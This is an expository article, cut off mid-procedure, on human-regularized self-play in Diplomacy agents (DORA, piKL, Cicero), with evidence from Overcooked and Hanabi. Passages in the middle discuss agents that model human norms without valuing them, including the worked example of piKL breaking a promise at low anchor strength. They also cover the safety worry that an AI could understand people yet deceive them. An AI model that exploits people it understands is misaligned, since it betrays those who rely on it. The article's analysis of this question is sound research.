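# Human-regularized self-play and Meta's Cicero: modelling human norms and adopting them as goals

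## Diplomacy, self-play, and the difference between predicting norms and valuing them

Human-regularized self-play is a method for training AI agents to play games well with people. The agent improves by playing against copies of itself, as the strongest chess and Go programs do, while a penalty keeps its play close to that of a model of how people play. Researchers at Meta developed the method in 2021 and 2022 for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them.

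Their best-known agent is Cicero, which also negotiates in English. The Diplomacy team at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, built Cicero, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

In Diplomacy, such a program plays with strangers who have their own habits and ideas of fair dealing. The agents therefore test whether a program that must cooperate with people has to learn their norms, and whether norms learned that way become part of its goals.

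### The game

Allan Calhamer finished designing Diplomacy in 1954. The board is a map of Europe in the years before the First World War, and the players play as Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. 34 of the board's 75 regions contain a supply center, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each center it controls. Russia starts with four centers and the others with three each, which leaves 12 unowned. A player who controls 18 wins outright.

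Each turn begins with talks, mostly private and in pairs. Every player then secretly writes one order for each unit. All the orders take effect at the same time, and no dice are used. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

Players need each other because of support orders. All units are equally strong and only one fits in a region, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A second unit can give up its own move to add its strength to the attack. In an example from Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a German army holds Burgundy, a French army attacks from Marseilles, and another French army supports the attack from Gascony. The attack wins two to one, and the German army must retreat. The supporting unit may belong to another player. If France had no second army nearby,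 an English army in Belgium could support the attack, but France would have to persuade England to do it. They would also have to agree on the exact move, because a support order fails unless it matches the move the other army makes.

Players' promises in Diplomacy are not binding. A rulebook diagram about blocked moves shows a Russian player who promises to leave Prussia but stays, so the German units ordered in behind him cannot move. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, nonetheless advised players to make alliances, because some will hold and a player without allies invites attack. He favoured deals that enforce themselves. For instance, Germany and Russia might agree to keep their units out of the border regions that contain no supply center. The first breach of such a deal captures nothing and gives the victim time to respond. He also warned against driving too hard a bargain,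 because the other side will break it.

In a variant called no-press Diplomacy, players cannot talk to each other. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) points out that they still communicate a little by using their orders as signals. For example, a player who supports a neighbour's unit unasked has more or less proposed an alliance.

### Scoring

A player who reaches 18 centers takes the whole score and the others get nothing. Most games stop before that, by agreement or at a fixed date, and the players then need a rule for dividing the points. One common rule splits them equally among the survivors. Meta's researchers mostly used sum-of-squares scoring, which *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) defines as

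$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

where $C_i$ is the number of centers that player $i$ controls. Suppose a game stops with four survivors on 14, 10, 6 and 4 centers. The squares are 196, 100, 36 and 16, which add up to 348, so the leader scores 196/348, or about 56%, and the others about 29%, 10% and 5%. The leader has 41% of the centers and well over half the points.

If the leader then takes two centers from the runner-up, the counts become 16, 8, 6 and 4. The sum of squares rises to 372, and the player on 6 drops from 10.3% to 9.7% without losing a center, so that player has a reason to help the runner-up. Seven identical players would each average a seventh of the score, about 14.3%, and *DipLLM* (2025), a more recent paper on Diplomacy agents, still uses that figure as the benchmark for equal performance.

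The scores in Diplomacy always add up to one, so any gain for one player is a loss for at least one other. But two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, and *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) therefore describes dealings between pairs as far from zero-sum, even when nobody can talk.

### Policies, best responses and self-play

Calhamer gives a small tactical puzzle that helps explain the technical terms. Italy owns two centers, Tunis and Naples, and has one fleet nearby to guard them. A Turkish fleet can sail to either. If both fleets move to the same center, they block each other and Italy loses nothing. If they move to different centers, Turkey captures one.

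A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. Italy's policy might send its fleet to Naples 70% of the time and to Tunis 30%. A *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a given prediction of what the others will do. If Turkey correctly predicts Italy's 70–30 split, its best response is to sail for Tunis every time, which wins a center in 70% of cases. A *value function* estimates the score a player can expect from a position. The theoretical paper *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) defines a position's value relative to the policies of both players. Value depends on the other players' policies in practice too, so a position next to a reliable ally is worth more than the same position next to a traitor.

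Taken by itself, the puzzle is a *two-player zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Italy's best strategy is to choose each port half the time. Turkey then wins a center half the time whatever it does, and Italy doesn't need to know anything about the person playing Turkey.

A program can find such policies by *self-play*, improving against copies of itself. But if each side keeps switching to the best response against the other's latest policy, Italy guards Naples, so Turkey goes to Tunis, so Italy guards Tunis, and so on forever. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns of this kind of cycling in games with hidden information and in games that are not zero-sum. In the puzzle, averaging over the whole cycle solves the problem because it gives the safe half-and-half policy. More generally, Bakhtin and colleagues note that certain self-play algorithms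 converge in any finite two-player zero-sum game to a policy that no opponent can beat on average, provided that neither side starts with an advantage.

Self-play is no longer guaranteed to produce a strong player once a game involves cooperation. An agent trained only with copies of itself may learn to play in a way that conflicts with what people expect from an ally, and more computing power won't necessarily fix this.

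An alternative is to learn from people directly. *Behavioural cloning*, also called imitation learning, trains a model on recorded games to predict the orders that human players gave. The resulting policy reproduces human habits, including their blunders. Bakhtin and colleagues call pure cloning brittle because the model can learn accidental correlations between what players wrote and what they then did.

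### Measuring the distance from human play

To hold an agent near human play, its designers need a number for how far away it is. Meta's researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a human-imitation policy $\tau$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

with the sum running over the possible actions $a$. Say that people in a certain position support their ally 90% of the time and attack him 10% of the time. An agent that does each half the time has a divergence of

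$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.$$

An agent that copies the human frequencies has a divergence of zero, and one that always attacks has a divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.3. If the agent gives any probability to an action that people never take, the divergence is infinite. Swapping $\pi$ and $\tau$ changes the divergence, to 0.37 in the first example. piKL, the planning method behind Cicero, subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the expected score, so an unusual move must raise the expected score enough to offset the penalty.

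### What people do and what they hold one another to

The word "norm" can mean what people usually do (a *descriptive norm*) or what they hold one another to, with disapproval or worse for those who break it (a *prescriptive norm*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) similarly distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. The entry presents the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform, provided they hold both kinds of expectation.

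The two kinds of norm do not always coincide in behaviour. The entry cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. Someone who only counted actions would learn that the Ik hunted alone, but would see little sign of the sharing rule that explains why. A forecaster who did not know the rule would probably make a wrong prediction when a hunter had company.

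Diplomacy has both descriptive and prescriptive norms. How often French players keep their promises to England in the first year is descriptive, and anyone with enough recorded games can measure it. Prescriptive norms are more limited than in ordinary life because the rules permit lying, but they exist. Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules* (2023) remind beginners that being allowed to say anything doesn't mean they should, and that habitual liars run out of allies. Calhamer mentions players who threaten to throw the game to a rival unless they get help. He suggests, as one possible reply, that such threats are unethical because the player is sacrificing this game to gain credibility in the next. Behavioural cloning learns descriptive norms because it is trained to imitate what players do. It can learn prescriptive norms only through their effects on play, such as a neighbour retaliating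 even when it weakens his own position.

### Predicting and valuing

The first question about the Diplomacy agents is whether an agent that must cooperate with people has to model either kind of norm. An agent moving Italy's fleet could manage without doing so, but one whose army is waiting for English support probably couldn't. How much it needs to know about the English player is an empirical question.

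The second question is whether modelling human norms shapes the agent's goals or only its predictions. Suppose a confidence trickster and a loyal friend both know that Paul never reads a contract to the end, trusts anyone who asks after his daughter, and would be too ashamed to go to the police. They can predict what he will do equally well, but the trickster uses the prediction to decide when to cheat him, while the friend uses it to make sure he reads the contract this time. In the terms above, both play a best response to the same predicted policy, but they differ in what they count as a good outcome. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* makes much the same point about Cicero's technology, which could in principle be used to teach a conversation partner a new skill or to defraud him.

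Good conduct alone won't show whether an agent values a norm or merely predicts it, at least for a while, because a competent deceiver also keeps small promises. Calhamer advises Diplomacy players never to betray an ally for the sake of a single unit and to strike only when the blow will be overwhelming, so a player who has kept his word for years may be loyal or may be waiting for that chance. The informative cases are those in which the agent would benefit from breaking the norm and can tell that it would.

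Human motives are also mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists as an open issue among researchers how far the motivation to follow norms is intrinsic and how far it is instrumental, a means to something else. An older sociological theory held that people internalize norms in childhood and then conform whether or not anyone would punish them. The evidence for it as a general account is poor, and people's beliefs about what others expect of them often explain more of their behaviour. The KL penalty adds a complication that is missing from the story about Paul, because it puts a model of human behaviour into the quantity that the planner maximizes. This looks like more than prediction, though favouring what people usually do is still different from caring about what they think is right.

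Some AI safety researchers argue that an advanced AI could understand perfectly well what people want and have no motive to act on it. If they are right, better models of people won't make an AI safe by themselves, and they will make a system with bad aims more dangerous. If instead the need to cooperate tends to make agents adopt human norms as goals, the outlook is somewhat better, and it would also matter whether AI systems come to understand people before or after they become capable strategists. The Diplomacy agents are far simpler than the systems that worry these researchers, but they are useful as evidence because their designers published the formulas, so readers can check which part predicts the other players and which part sets the agent's goals.

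## Why self-play alone fails with human partners

The claim that an agent must model people to cooperate with them rests on four premises. First, games that reward cooperation usually have many workable conventions, which are ways of coordinating that succeed only if the other players follow them too. Second, people use only a few of these conventions. Third, self-play from scratch settles on a convention without regard to what people do. Fourth, an agent's score with people depends on matching their conventions. If all four are true, an agent that has played only with copies of itself will do well with people only by luck.

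### The driving-side game

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each keeps left or right. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| **First driver keeps right** | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |

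A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

Suppose a driver is trained by self-play, starting from a random policy that keeps right 55% of the time. Against a copy of itself, keeping right earns 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−5) = −1.7 on average, and keeping left earns −2.3. Training therefore makes the driver keep right more often, until it does so every time and scores 1. If it had started at 45%, the same process would have taught it to keep left. In Britain, the driver that learned to keep right will crash into everyone it meets. Longer training would not have helped, because the driver already had the highest possible score in training.

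Tossing a coin, which kept Italy safe in Calhamer's puzzle, doesn't help here either. A driver who chooses each side half the time averages −2 whatever the other driver does.

This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games. These games can also have several equilibria, but all of them give a player the same expected score, and a policy from any of them guarantees at least that score against every opponent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent makes a move that it expects to be worth 3 points and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative game, it makes a move that is worth 8 points if the human gives the best reply, but it gets 1, the worst possible result, when the human doesn't.

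*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tested a larger version of the driving game. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting one another. The researchers trained 20 such groups separately. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent that moved to a group with the opposite habit scored much worse.

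The researchers fixed this with only 20 observations of the group the agent was about to join, two for each driver. They added a term to the agent's training objective that rewarded agreement with these observations. The agent learned the correct side of the road, although 20 observations were far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation alone. The added term is similar to the anchor later used in Meta's Diplomacy agents. The remedy also shows a weakness in the argument, because the agent lacked only one fact about the other drivers, and learning one fact about people is much less than modelling them.

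Self-play can also favor a worse convention. In another of their games, two agents could each earn 1 point by gathering plants or 5 points by stepping on a stag together. Stepping on the stag alone earned nothing. Early in training the agents rarely arrived at the same moment, so they learned to ignore the stag, and no self-play run led to the better convention of hunting it together. Training with enough recordings of agents that did hunt often led to that convention.

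### DORA

The main evidence from Diplomacy is DORA, an agent that learned the game without seeing any human play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) built it mainly to deal with the number of possible moves. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal combinations of orders in a single turn, too many for a program to examine them all.

DORA has two neural networks. One is a value function, and the other proposes plausible moves. In each position that comes up in self-play, the program takes up to 50 proposed moves for each player and looks for an equilibrium of that single turn, treating the positions that could follow as worth whatever the value network estimates. It finds the equilibrium approximately, by simulating the turn 256 times and shifting each player's probabilities toward moves that would have scored better. Then it usually plays a move from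 the equilibrium, and occasionally a random one from the list so that it sees new positions. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium policy, and the value network learns from the rule

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the estimated value of position $s$, $r(s)$ is any reward received there, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of the combined moves $a$ in the equilibrium, and $f(s,a)$ is the position they lead to. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Every estimate thus assumes that all players will keep following DORA's own equilibrium.

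The program also has to find good moves that its proposal network has missed. In one game, the agent, playing France against a human Austria, had an army next to Austria's centers and rated its position highly. Only two of Austria's more than four million legal moves would dislodge the army. The proposal network had missed both, but human players soon spotted them. DORA therefore generates up to 1,000 variations on its best candidates by picking a spot on the map and changing the orders of the units around it. It adds the variation that does best against the current equilibrium to the candidates, then recalculates the equilibrium.

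Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA, which had learned without human data, on a two-player variant, France against Austria, with the normal map and rules. Its opponents were five strong players, including the variant's top-ranked player on the site webDiplomacy, who could practise against DORA as much as they liked. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. Its overall score, corrected for lucky guesses, was 78%. DORA was clearly better than the best human players, but a program trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of their games, so it was still some way from the equilibrium it should reach in theory.

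In the seven-player game the results were different. The researchers played one agent against six copies of another, so an equal share of the score would be about 14.3%. Two of the opponents, DipNet and SearchBot, were built from human data. DipNet is the imitation policy from *No Press Diplomacy*, and SearchBot adds a search over moves to an imitation policy. The "human-started agent" in the table learned by much the same self-play method as DORA, but it began with networks trained on human games. During training it considered only moves that a human-imitation policy proposed.

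| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA's 11.0% among SearchBots may not be due to weakness at the seven-player game, since a lone SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. Weakness is also hard to square with the matches between the two DORA runs, which differed only in their random seed. Each run scored well under an equal share among copies of the other. This may be because a support order must match the supported move, so two allies who both want to attack Burgundy have to agree on which unit moves and which one supports. Either arrangement works if both follow it, but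 each training run can settle on a different one.

These opponents were programs, and SearchBot's habits are only roughly human. Meta's researchers later found that DORA also did badly in games with people.

The results also show that skill makes up for some of the mismatch in conventions. When the researchers retrained the DipNet policy with a network like DORA's, the new imitator scored 23.4% among six DipNets, about the same as DORA, but only 2.1% among six SearchBots. So DORA, which had never seen a human game, did at least as well among human-like agents as a plain imitator of humans. The fourth premise is therefore true only to a degree.

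Starting from human play helped a lot, but the benefit shrank as self-play went on. The human-started agent scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. A version that could update its own move proposals during training did worse, scoring 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. More self-play presumably made these agents better at playing with themselves while moving them away from the conventions they started with. Diplodocus, the agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), uses most of DORA's training loop but starts from human imitation and keeps the same human anchor throughout.

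### Support orders before and after self-play

An earlier experiment in *No Press Diplomacy* measured cooperation more directly. The researchers trained DipNet to imitate people, then improved a copy by self-play. They counted how often each version supported another power's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it.

After self-play, the share of support orders that backed other powers rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those orders that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Multiplying these shares shows that about 0.75% of the imitation agent's support orders effectively helped another player, compared with about 0.5% of the self-play agent's. The figure was about 1.1% in human games without messages.

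The decline in cooperation may have little to do with conventions. During self-play the agent earned a point for each center it gained and lost one for each center it lost, which favours grabbing territory over helping a neighbour. The researchers compared the result to earlier findings that simple learning methods fail to discover cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game it is clear which move is cooperative, and the difficulty is making cooperation worthwhile. The loss of cooperation also did not make the agent weaker among agents that imitate people. A lone self-play agent won 14.0% of its games against six imitation agents, while a lone imitation agent won 6.2% against six self-play agents.

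### Overcooked

Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because training without human data might prepare an agent for whatever convention it meets. Researchers have tested this mostly in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn the same reward for every soup they serve. The cooks have to stay out of each other's way and divide the work.

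Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people in five kitchens, about 16 recordings per kitchen, and trained a behavioural-cloning model on half of them. They trained an agent to work well with that model, and compared it with agents trained by ordinary self-play and agents trained together in a population. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second human model held back for testing.

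The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. In the two kitchens where the human model was poor, the advantage largely disappeared.

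In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the upper of two pots and waited there for a soup while their human partner was filling the lower one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they kept trying to go round in one direction and bumped into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots, and usually followed the person's choice of route when it carried onions.

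The human model behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so Carroll and colleagues considered whether it had helped only by teaching the agent to cope with a wider range of situations. If so, any other source of variety would have worked as well. They thought this unlikely, but two years later a team at DeepMind showed that variety could replace the human data.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starts. They saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. Then they trained a new agent to get the best results with all 96 of these partners, a method they call fictitious co-play. They varied the starts to get partners with different conventions, and the stages to get partners with different levels of skill.

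In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent served more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model following Carroll and colleagues. People also preferred it as a partner. It picked up some human habits without having seen any, such as dividing its work almost equally between two pots, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

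This is the best evidence against the claim that an agent must learn from people to work with them, but the rival was easier to beat than it sounds. The researchers had only five recordings of human pairs for each kitchen and used half of that data to train the rival's human model. The result shows that a varied pool of artificial partners can beat a human model trained on very little data, but not whether it would beat a good one.

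When the researchers left out the half-trained and untrained partners, the agent's average fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7 with a human-imitation model and from 8.6 to 1.0 with a randomly behaving partner, even though the remaining 32 partners still followed different conventions. Much of the trouble with self-play in Overcooked therefore seems to come from its partners being too competent, since people hesitate, stand still and make mistakes. Unfamiliar human conventions are at most part of the problem in this game.

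Later work found that the method can fail when a person's goal differs from that of the training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The partners in the pool played in different ways, but all had learned to maximize the same score, which in this kitchen meant making onion soup. An agent trained with them ignored the person's tomatoes and spoiled the soup by adding onions. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method might produce poor partners if the score did not reflect how people approach the task.

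Others have tried to create variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi on a set of different conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four agents to beat the average that people reached with an expert human partner, although the margin was barely significant (p = 0.045). In 2,349 of 5,000 situations where the conventions could have mattered, people's play matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%. In the rest, it did not clearly fit any single one. The idea that people stick to a few conventions is therefore only partly right in Overcooked, and an agent can often play adequately without knowing which one its partner is following.

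### Hanabi

Hanabi depends on conventions much more than Overcooked does. It is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. Hints are limited, so players often give them extra meanings. For example, a hint about a colour may also mean "play this card now". The highest possible score is 25.

Self-play agents invent extra meanings for their actions, and partners from other training runs don't understand them. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning agents from separate runs scored slightly more than zero when they played together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with the same leading self-play method. The agents averaged 24.0 points when paired with themselves and 2.5 when paired with one another. In one pair, the first agent used a colour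 hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy, other-play, that needs no human data. The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so any convention that gives red a special meaning is arbitrary. During training, other-play shuffles the colours differently for each partner. Conventions that depend on a particular colour then stop working, and the agents have to find ones that survive the shuffle. Formally, the method looks for

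$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected score of the pair, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two partners' policies, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine because they are worth more, but agents trained in separate runs will usually have settled on different ones. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. Other-play earns 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, because it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

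Other-play raised the average score between separately trained Hanabi agents to 15.3, and to 22.1 when combined with another training aid. The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. With the other-play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot had averaged almost 21 points with bots from training runs that differed only in their random seed, so its scores with other bots were a poor guide to its scores with people.

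For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on an online Hanabi site averaged 17 points, while people playing with the best rule-based agents, whose programmers had written human conventions into them, averaged 15. The players and scoring rules differ too much for a strict ranking, but other-play came close to what programmers achieved by studying people.

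People's opinions of their partners are less favourable than these scores, so a good score is not enough if the aim is a partner that people want to play with. The same paper notes that people still consider rule-based agents better teammates than learning agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) included an other-play bot in its experiments because the bot was known to score high with other programs but get poor ratings from people, citing a 2021 study by Siu and colleagues.

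Training on human data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested Hanabi agents that learned from people. The agents tended to work better with non-experts, while experts, each with more than 500 hours of play, did clearly better with other experts. The groups were small and the results had large uncertainties. But conventions vary between groups of people, and an agent that has learned the average player's habits may still coordinate poorly with the best players.

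### Language

In Overcooked and Hanabi, a designer can list the main ways partners might differ. In reply to this line of work, the Cicero team argues that no collection of diverse partners could cover a space as large as natural language.

In a small experiment by Lerer and Peysakhovich, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, and could use any of 20 symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. A pool of 32 independently trained speakers, the size that worked in Overcooked, would cover less than half a percent of them. In a Diplomacy message, a player may name any of 75 regions, propose several moves, make them conditional on someone else's behaviour, and hint at a threat. Strouse and colleagues conceded that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large pool.

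Other-play doesn't solve this problem. It finds conventions that two strangers could both work out from the rules of the game, but nobody can work out from the rules of Diplomacy what "Burgundy" means to an English speaker. The driving game is a simpler example of the same problem. Left and right are interchangeable and no third option stands out, so other-play can do no better than the coin toss, which scores −2 on average.

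### Agents that adapt, and people who adapt to them

An agent might also learn its partner's conventions while playing, just as a driver new to Britain can learn which side of the road to use by watching the traffic. *CooT* (2025) does this in Overcooked with a model that adjusts to its partner based on their play so far, without further training.

Such an agent needs no human data in training, but it still has to learn about people. It does so during play, from its actual partner, which may even give it a better model than data from strangers would. This works best when early mistakes do little harm and the partner's behaviour quickly reveals the convention. Neither condition holds in Diplomacy, where a badly matched support order can lose a center, a player has only a few turns to read each neighbour before alliances form, and a neighbour who is about to attack has good reason to look friendly.

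Carroll and colleagues noticed that people also adapted to the self-play agents, gradually learning their quirks. In a cramped kitchen, these agents always delivered soup by the same path, even if someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The researchers think this is one reason self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a fixed human model.

If people adapt, the fourth premise weakens, because an agent that is strong enough or common enough could impose its own conventions instead of learning theirs. The six DORAs did this to the lone SearchBot. But a single agent playing with six people has much less power to do so. Each of them can choose an ally whose signals they already understand, and an agent whose moves look odd gives them a reason to choose someone else.

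### Three senses of "forced"

Very little follows logically from the four premises. In a game like driving, where the options are interchangeable and the players meet only once, an agent with no information about people can't do better than chance. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this. But the agent may need very little information, and it doesn't have to learn it. A programmer can write "keep left in Britain" in a single line, and a car that follows this rule will drive safely there without modelling any person.

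In practice, learning from people may be the only method that works well enough at one time but not later. The 2021 Overcooked study showed that an agent can do without a human model, although the 2019 study alone could have suggested otherwise. For seven-player Diplomacy, the case for learning from people was strong when DORA appeared, since a similar self-play method scored 36.3% among SearchBots from a human start and 11.0% from scratch. But Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA only against itself, so their experiment doesn't show how an agent would have done after training with a large and varied set of artificial partners.

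The claim that self-play alone fails with human partners is most convincing for certain domains. Self-play without human data produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players don't need allies, so the claim doesn't apply to every game with more than two players. An agent most needs to learn from people when conventions are numerous and arbitrary, when learning them during play is slow or damaging, and when the people it plays with don't need to adapt to it. Diplomacy without messages meets these conditions fairly well, and Diplomacy in English meets them almost completely.

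Even then, the agent only has to learn what people do and what they mean by their words, plus any prescriptive norms that affect play.

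## How piKL keeps a planner close to human play

A program that only imitates people usually plays worse than they do. Maia1900, a chess model trained on games between players rated 1900 to 1999 on the website Lichess, is clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games. Self-play makes programs stronger, but it also produced DORA, whose play conflicts with human habits. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, by Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues, introduces a method between the two, piKL, which plans for a high score but penalizes departures from human play.

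### A price on unusual moves

An ordinary planner looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that gives player $i$ the highest expected score $u_i$ when the other players follow the policies $\pi_{-i}$. piKL subtracts a penalty from that score:

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy, a behavioural-cloning model of what people do in player $i$'s position. The anchor strength $\lambda_i$ sets how many points each unit of KL divergence subtracts from the player's objective. At λ = 0.1, each unit subtracts 0.1 points, which in Diplomacy is a tenth of the total score shared among the seven players. A sensible λ therefore depends on how the game is scored. In Hanabi, where a team can earn 25 points, Jacob and colleagues used values as high as 50.

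DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, had already used a similar penalty during training to keep its strategies varied, and developers of language models use one too. Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the program was choosing a move, and they wanted human-like play as a goal in itself.

### The solution for fixed opponents

Suppose first that the other players' policies do not change. Each action $a$ then has a definite expected score $Q(a)$, and the planner has to maximize

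$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

with probabilities that add up to one. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. Every action must therefore have the same marginal value:

$$Q(a) - \lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = \text{constant}$$

Solving this for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

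To check that this is the maximum, we can rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\lambda \ln Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second lowers the objective unless $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The planner thus starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's score. For any two actions,

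$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\tau(a)}{\tau(b)}\; e^{(Q(a)-Q(b))/\lambda}$$

When λ is very large, the exponential factor is close to 1 and the planner imitates people. As λ approaches zero, the planner puts all its probability on the highest-scoring action. But piKL never chooses an action to which the anchor gives zero probability, however high its score.

### A promise at different anchor strengths

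Suppose France has promised England to stay out of the English Channel. People in this position keep the promise 95% of the time, so the human odds of breaking it are 1 to 19. France's expected score is 0.20 if it keeps the promise and 0.25 if it breaks it. piKL multiplies the human odds of breaking it by $e^{0.05/\lambda}$, where 0.05 is the difference in expected score.

| λ | Factor applied to the odds of breaking | Chance of breaking |
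|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 89% |
| 0.003 | about 17 million | almost 100% |

The two choices are equally likely at λ = 0.05/ln 19, or about 0.017. France shifts from mostly faithful to mostly treacherous within a fairly narrow range of λ, while its situation and its model of people stay the same.

When λ is low, it hardly matters how rare betrayal is among people. If only one person in a million broke this promise, piKL at λ = 0.003 would still break it about 95% of the time. England's likely revenge counts only through the 0.25, which is supposed to include everything that happens later in the game.

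The penalty also isn't specific to broken promises. If people gave a brilliant order only 5% of the time because it is hard to spot, piKL would penalize it by the same amount.

### Several players at once

In a real game the other players also choose actions, so $Q(a)$ depends on policies the planner has not yet worked out. piKL handles this by adapting Hedge, an older algorithm that looks for an equilibrium by repeated simulation, much as DORA does. The procedure for one turn of no-press Diplomacy is as follows.

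1. The program draws up to 30 plausible sets of orders for each player from the imitation policy.
2. It calculates a current policy for every player, using the formula below.
3. It draws one set of orders for each player from these policies.
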